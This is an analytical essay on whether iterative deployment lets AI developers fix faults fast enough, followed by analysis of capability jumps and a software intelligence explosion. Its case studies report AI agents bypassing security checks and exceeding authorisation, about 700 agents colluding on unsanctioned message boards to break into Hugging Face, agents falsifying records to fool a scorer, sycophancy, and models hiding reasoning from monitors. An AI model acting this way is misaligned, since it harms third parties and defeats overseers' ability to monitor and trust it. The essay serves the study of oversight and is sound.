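The most important omission is probably that AI could also speed up the fixing. If AI speeds up safety work by the same factor as everything else, L shrinks in proportion to T and capability growth during the lag stays the same. But some parts of the lag are hard to shorten. Suppose a three-month lag consists of two months of engineering and one month of waiting for evidence and decisions. AI then makes research and engineering 12 times as fast, so capability doubles every month instead of every year. The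 engineering now takes five days, but the waiting still takes a month. Capability grows 2.2 times before the fix arrives, compared with 8 times if the whole lag had stayed at three months and 1.2 times before the speedup.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI aims for each generation of AI to help make the next one safer and easier to control. That requires AI that is good at safety research as well as capability research, and the two skills may not improve together. Pachocki writes that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also warns that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

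A developer can also stop a faulty system long before knowing how to repair it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

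A quick stop matters because it limits the damage during the lag. But it doesn't help with faults that the monitors miss, and rivals keep improving their models while one company repairs its own.

### Carrying lessons over and holding releases back

A fix that arrives in time may still fail on the next system. Pachocki considers generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become smarter, they work with more abstract ideas in situations less like their training, and developers can't be sure that good behaviour will carry over. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI similarly concedes that insights from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

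Mowshowitz expects "phase changes" between models, after which old precautions either stop working or no longer match the threats. He thinks it quite likely that safety methods will fail just as their failure becomes far more dangerous, because one change helps cause the other. If he is right, lessons from earlier models would not carry over in a takeoff that keeps changing how AI works, even if every measure of capability rises smoothly. This problem might be especially bad in an explosion driven by automated research, which could introduce several new training methods within a few months.

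*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could work in careful steps from a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on to one that accepts correction everywhere. It leaves this possibility open, but describes trying to build a superintelligence of this kind as reckless and likely to fail.

Learning from deployment helps only if developers are willing to hold back the next system because of what they learn. Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. There is some evidence that OpenAI will hold back. In August 2026 it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement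 learning run on hold. In September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

A two-week pause is a modest test, however, and the faster the takeoff, the further a company falls behind by pausing. Rivals that carry on for those two weeks gain about 3 per cent on the company that stops if capability doubles every year, and nearly 40 per cent if it doubles every month. A very fast takeoff with several close competitors would therefore put developers under the most pressure not to pause when they have the least time for repairs.

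OpenAI's answer is to ask for common rules. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November 2026. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

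## What has deployment taught developers so far?

OpenAI has published enough about its own failures to test the idea of learning from deployment on real cases. Four cases from April 2025 to September 2026 range from a chatbot that flattered its users to a break-in at another company. They aren't a random sample, because outsiders mostly hear about faults that a company chooses to describe or can't hide.

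### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several training changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

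Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the user trial, and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery. It measured users' approval, and training on much the same signal had helped to cause the problem.

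OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, fully withdrawing the update five days after first releasing it. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Even if AI capability had been doubling every month, it would have grown by only about 12 per cent in those five days.

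OpenAI could move this fast because it didn't need to understand the fault to remove it. It had an earlier version that behaved better, and users lost little by going back. This would not have worked if the earlier version had the same fault.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

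### The long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI found a fault in a model at an earlier stage, while only its own staff had access to it. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

That July, OpenAI reported that this model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one test, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to report its results only on the company's internal chat. It instead followed the task's public rules, under which entrants submit their results to a public website. It spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have prevented this, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other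 entrants had already seen the method, so the leak, though harmless, could not be reversed. Every record-breaking entry in the following weeks cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task.

On another occasion the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve, and bypassed a security check that was blocking it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so controls that approve one action at a time missed their combined effect. OpenAI had designed its existing tests for models that work for shorter periods, and those tests missed this behaviour too.

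OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Models that did better on these tests also behaved better in real use, which is some evidence that the tests measured the right thing. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the new model to remember them. It then added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it.

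To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of those misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine it was using, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The results are encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and a rerun doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. Testing a safeguard on the failures that prompted it also provides little evidence about how it would handle new kinds of failure.

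OpenAI doesn't say when it paused access, so the correction lag is uncertain, but it was probably between a few weeks and a few months. OpenAI published its account on 20 July. By then, staff had had the model back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access. A week before publication, however, other OpenAI agents had been breaking into another company.

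### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Here is the course of events:

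| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start to use unsanctioned message boards |
| 26 June | Agents gain full control of an internal OpenAI software store |
| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test set up the main board, and over 50 join within hours |
| 10 July | Agents start trying to get into private parts of Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents break into its servers, with about 700 taking part by the afternoon |
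| 12 July | The attack fades as many agents reach the end of their runs |
| 19 July | Date of the last entries in the copy of the board that OpenAI took the next day |

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how it worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly to help other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

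Testing the agents one at a time would probably have missed most of this. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability wouldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Hugging Face's security alarms picked up the intrusion, so an outside company did some of the observing that the developer is supposed to do in the loop.

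The most troubling date in the table is the first one. The fault appeared in a mild form two months before it did any harm outside OpenAI, which is what iterative deployment needs. Yet OpenAI had not stopped the message boards by July, either because nobody had noticed them or because nobody saw where they could lead. OpenAI also had not applied the lesson of the long-running model widely enough. It had built a monitor for whole sessions by then, but it lists universal monitoring of this kind among the steps it took to secure GPT-6 Astra, which it introduced that September.

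Diagnosis was also hard. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. The investigators found several errors in the copies' work and couldn't rule out that the copies had lied. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though the cases they found were all small trials. The investigators thought a careful person with enough time would have done better, but no person could have covered so much material in six days. Developers who investigate faults in large groups of agents already depend on AI to keep up.

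The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded both questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to look into root causes after such incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI acted before it had a full explanation. It deactivated the unreleased model and isolated its test environments more strictly (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also started to revise its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By September, new models like GPT-6 Astra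 had to pass an alignment test before staff could use them.

These safeguards came three to four months after the first message boards. That lag is tolerable if capability doubles every six months, but far too long if it doubles every month.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during their own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. So the fault probably comes from something the companies all do, and fixing it at one company does not fix the others' models.

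### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught its next serious fault before release. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*).

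A change in how OpenAI makes launch decisions is the best evidence so far that lessons from deployment carry over. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts and did not let its deception tests block a launch. Seventeen months later, poor results on honesty and unauthorised behaviour were enough to stop a launch. OpenAI had promised this change after the GPT-4o episode, although the events of July 2026 probably did more to cause it.

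The ability to recognise the fault carried over to later models, but the fix was less durable. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had broken its limits less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that the newer model might be harder to monitor. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, got worse again. Jain explained that it had become more persistent in completing its tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence also makes such a model useful, so developers who train for it may well bring back a fault they had reduced in the previous model.

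A week before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It was the company's second pause in about six weeks.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for holding the model back, but objects that a private company shouldn't be making such decisions. His objection matters because the last step of the loop depended entirely on the judgement of a company with a product to sell. OpenAI was cautious this time, but a company further behind its rivals might have released the model after seeing the same test results.

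### Who learns from models that stay inside?

Holding a model back protects users, but it also prevents them from helping to find its faults. Developers may soon hold back all their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that these models are far more powerful than the public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

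The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence of a gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. The public saw what these models can do at their best but has no comparable way to find out how they misbehave.

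A company can still learn a lot from its own staff. A few expert testers sensed the problem with GPT-4o when the trial users did not, and limited internal use exposed the faults of the long-running model. But internal use isn't a safe way to learn. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

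The bigger loss is independent knowledge. Outsiders now depend on evaluators whom the companies invite in, and the companies limit what those evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to fix faults, but the redactions also prevent other researchers from checking the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

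Inspections can also go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month ending 16 March. By May, OpenAI's agents were using unsanctioned message boards.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment is the most revealing of these outside checks. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report covered the period up to mid-July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far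 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

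### A working loop, or luck?

OpenAI drew an optimistic lesson from the long-running model, which was that starting with limited access had let it find and close the gaps before expanding that access. A defender of iterative deployment can also point out that OpenAI caught the GPT-4o fault after release, the long-running model's faults during internal use, and GPT-6.1 Astra's before launch. Each time, OpenAI was able to withdraw or withhold the model before the fault did lasting damage on a large scale.

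The break-in doesn't fit this pattern, because the agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI had deployed the research model to anyone. Releasing models in careful steps can't prevent harm that happens before the first release. Developers have to contain and watch a model from the start of training, when they know least about how it behaves.

It is also hard to credit the loop with limiting the harm in July. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get a better score on a test. They falsified records to fool the automatic scorer, but left their reasoning visible in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say the attack declined because many agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, and because it wasn't producing useful results. Agents with a more harmful aim, or better reasons to hide from people, could have done far more damage with the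 same access. Giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the attack to argue for slowing down.

One way to tell the two readings apart is to check whether the same fault gets rarer from one model to the next, as it should if the loop is working. So far OpenAI has clearly improved at finding agents that overstep their limits, but it is not clear that it has improved at building agents that stay within them. The loop deserves credit in the GPT-4o case and for keeping GPT-6.1 Astra away from the public, but luck and limited ability explain the outcome in July better than the loop does.

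This matters because models' limited ability offers some protection, which disappears as they improve. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models already sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Investigators of a future attack might therefore lack the candid transcripts that made the July attack understandable.

Developers have to reason from the models they have already seen. In one report, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as one argument that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, but it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

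## Do AI capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps?

Shah and colleagues support Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity by arguing that large jumps are rare in the history of technology and that AI's general ability has risen fairly smoothly so far. They add that individual skills sometimes jump, but hardly ever from useless to reliable in one step, and that the reasons people give for expecting future jumps are weak. Results published since their 2025 paper can test these claims.

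### Jumps in the history of technology

Shah and colleagues argue that jumps become less likely when thousands of people are working towards the same goal. The work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.

Their historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the past rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

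AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to a century or more. But many occurred in records so erratic that it was unclear where the trend had been heading. Only ten events clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons.

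These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts (2019) mostly investigated cases that looked likely to contain them. It started from about ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. About a third of the trends it investigated had a large, clear jump, and the share among technologies in general should be lower. But the investigators may have missed some jumps, since they followed certain trends for only short periods.

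Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contained a jump of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, though its result could be compared with only two earlier years.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI can progress a lot in a year. If some ability doubles every four months, a ten-year jump is a billionfold gain (30 doublings), and a one-year jump is an eightfold gain. AI Impacts would not have counted the smaller jump, yet it could easily defeat safeguards that developers had tested only on the previous model.

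Some of the ten jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But no aeroplane flew the distance non-stop until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks anyone watching trends in rocket speed could have predicted the similar jump that came when the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957.

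An AI agent could cross a threshold of this kind too. Suppose a company can leave an agent in charge of a research project only if the agent can work for a week without a serious mistake. Its reliability might improve for years with little effect before the agent suddenly becomes useful. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument for future jumps. They answer that other technologies have thresholds too, yet jumps are still rare. That answer relies on the same historical record as their first claim, so their fourth claim adds little to it.

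### How the choice of measure matters

Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what one measures and which past trend one expected to continue. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and against that trend the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the past trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of an explosion of a given size.

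A similar problem arose with "emergent abilities" in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used this term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the apparent jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. To see the effect, take a task with ten steps, where a single mistake means failure:

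| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The ability in the left-hand column rises steadily, while the score in the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the curves became smoother and more predictable when they gave partial credit. Sparse data can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, for example when researchers have tested only five models of very different sizes.

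This explanation is only partly reassuring. Someone who wants a working program, or a working cyberattack, cares about the right-hand column. Shah and colleagues admit this, and add that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them. They rely more on the rarity of dramatic jumps, even under strict scoring. They found only a few cases in which performance rose from the level of guessing to over 90 per cent. In both of the examples they describe, the larger model had used roughly ten times as much training compute or more, and developers seldom take such a big step.

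Averages over many tests are easier to predict than scores on single tests. Among the studies that Shah and colleagues cite, Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. Owen (2024) found errors of up to 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times the compute, so a forecast of 50 per cent could mean an actual score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

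An average can also hide an important jump. If a model goes from 0 to 100 per cent on one of 50 tests, its average rises by only two points. Shah and colleagues accept such narrow surprises because a model with one new skill usually still lacks other skills it would need to do serious harm.

### Two steep curves

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

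The rise is too large to be only an artefact, but these scores don't show that capabilities jumped. They are eight months apart, and OpenAI alone released at least one other major model in between. The starting score was also low by design, because the test's makers looked for problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. The scores most likely reflect very fast but continuous improvement in a fairly narrow skill.

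Part of the score depends on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard setup. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 also came from this kind of software, not from better models. Because it needs no new training run, such software could turn the overhang that worries Shah and colleagues into a real jump.

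The Remote Labor Index is a broader benchmark that measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

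The rise from 21 to 41.3 per cent is larger in percentage points than all the progress before it. But this index also gives no credit for work that nearly meets the standard, so it may be fairer to compare the odds of success. These rose about tenfold between 2.5 and 21 per cent, and then 2.6-fold between 21 and 41.3 per cent. Progress still seems to have sped up, because the first rise took the eleven months up to GPT-6 Astra and the second took only the two months before Fable 5.2. At the earlier pace, the odds would have grown only about 1.5-fold in those two months.

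That makes the Remote Labor Index the best candidate for a recent jump in general ability, though not a strong one. The models on either side of the gap come from different companies or product lines, so the gap isn't a step from one version to the next. An agent that still fails on most projects also hasn't gone from useless to reliable.

### Why jumps are getting harder to detect

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Unlike a percentage score, it has no ceiling of 100 per cent. Its growth has passed one fairly good test of continuity. Some people had expected companies' huge increases in reinforcement learning to push the horizon to eight hours by the summer of 2025. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened. The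 horizon was doubling faster, about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, but it hadn't made a very large jump.

The next surprise was harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, while growth at the 2025 rate would have produced about seven and a half. But as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold increase.

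The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimated how long a human would take. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 tasks in the range it considers relevant, so solving one or two more raises a model's horizon noticeably. The post also points out that many of those tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which companies specifically train their models.

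The scale of METR's time-horizon chart may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 with a small improvement, but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though the chart shows both as tenfold gains.

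METR's time horizon chart is good evidence of fast exponential growth, but poor evidence about whether one particular model jumped. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

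In METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

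Long tasks also take many hours of expert work to calibrate. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, and the tasks might become too easy for models soon afterwards.

Progress looks less dramatic in companies' own work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Benchmarks therefore seem to show steeper growth partly because their tasks are chosen to have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

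Poor measurement is a problem for DeepMind's strategy even if progress is perfectly smooth. Shah and colleagues point out that developers need wider safety margins when improvements are harder to predict. With a confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, developers would have to prepare for a model far stronger than their best estimate suggests.

### Better models without more computing power

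Continuity also depends on which input goes on the horizontal axis. Training compute is easy to count, but it is becoming a worse guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

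Kaplan was responding to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits on AI progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures alongside an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
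| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than either, yet it scores lower than o1. OpenAI had put work into a different stage of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, so o1 looks like a sudden jump when capability is plotted against that loss.

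One measure that includes better methods is "effective compute", which multiplies growth in computing power by gains in efficiency. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year. By these estimates, better algorithms account for roughly 45 to 55 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan's account suggests a higher share at Anthropic.

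However, effective compute can make progress look smooth by definition. Researchers measure an algorithm's efficiency by how much compute it needs to reach a given score. If a new method suddenly produces a far better model from the same compute, they record a jump in efficiency, which raises effective compute too. Capability plotted against effective compute therefore still rises smoothly. To test continuity properly, researchers would need a separate measure of the effort behind the new method, such as staff hours and the compute spent on experiments.

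Kaplan's point weakens one practical reason to expect a gradual takeoff, which is that new data centres take a long time to build and outsiders can see them going up. A better algorithm can run on chips that a company already has, and its rivals and regulators may not hear about it for months. This doesn't show that progress is discontinuous, however. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up, as Shah and colleagues would expect.

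AI is also starting to contribute to the research effort itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research.

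## Could automated AI research cause a software-only intelligence explosion?

AI already helps people build better AI, and better AI should help more. If AI took over nearly all AI research, progress might keep speeding up by itself, even without new chips.

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems that do research would find a better training method or a way to run models with less compute. Their developer could then run more of these systems, or smarter ones, on the same chips. This larger or smarter workforce would get more research done each month, so the next improvement would come sooner. Human research lacks this feedback loop because a better algorithm doesn't increase the number of human researchers.

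But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the one before. Progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the amount of work each new gain requires.

### A model of the loop

The standard model relates the software level, A, to all the research effort so far, E. A is how much AI research a company can get out of a fixed set of chips. The model assumes that A = E^r, where r measures how strongly software improves with effort. If r is 1.5, doubling E multiplies A by about 2.8, or one and a half doublings. Once AI does all the research, E grows at a rate proportional to A, because doubling A doubles the AI workforce.

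For A to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 1.5, the work grows 1.6-fold from one doubling to the next and the time shrinks by about a fifth. If r is 0.7, the work grows 2.7-fold and the time grows by about a third. Here are the results if the first doubling takes four months:

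| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 3.2 months | 4 months | 5.4 months |
| Third doubling | 2.5 months | 4 months | 7.2 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 17 months | 40 months | 18 years |

With r at 1.5, any number of doublings would fit within about 19 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would eventually have to fall and the explosion would stop. We can't use the model to predict how far AI would get before then.

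With r at 0.7, each doubling of software takes longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion, but the initial speed-up can still cause a lot of trouble. Suppose software had been doubling once a year while people did the research. After automation, the first four doublings would take 26 months instead of 48, and the fifth would be the first to take longer than a year. Developers who had relied on four years to find and fix faults would have little more than two.

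### How large is r?

Tom Davidson's 2023 model gave about three years for the climb to AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains that this model included hardware research, growing spending on chips and the gradual automation of research. The later paper concentrates on what software alone could do.

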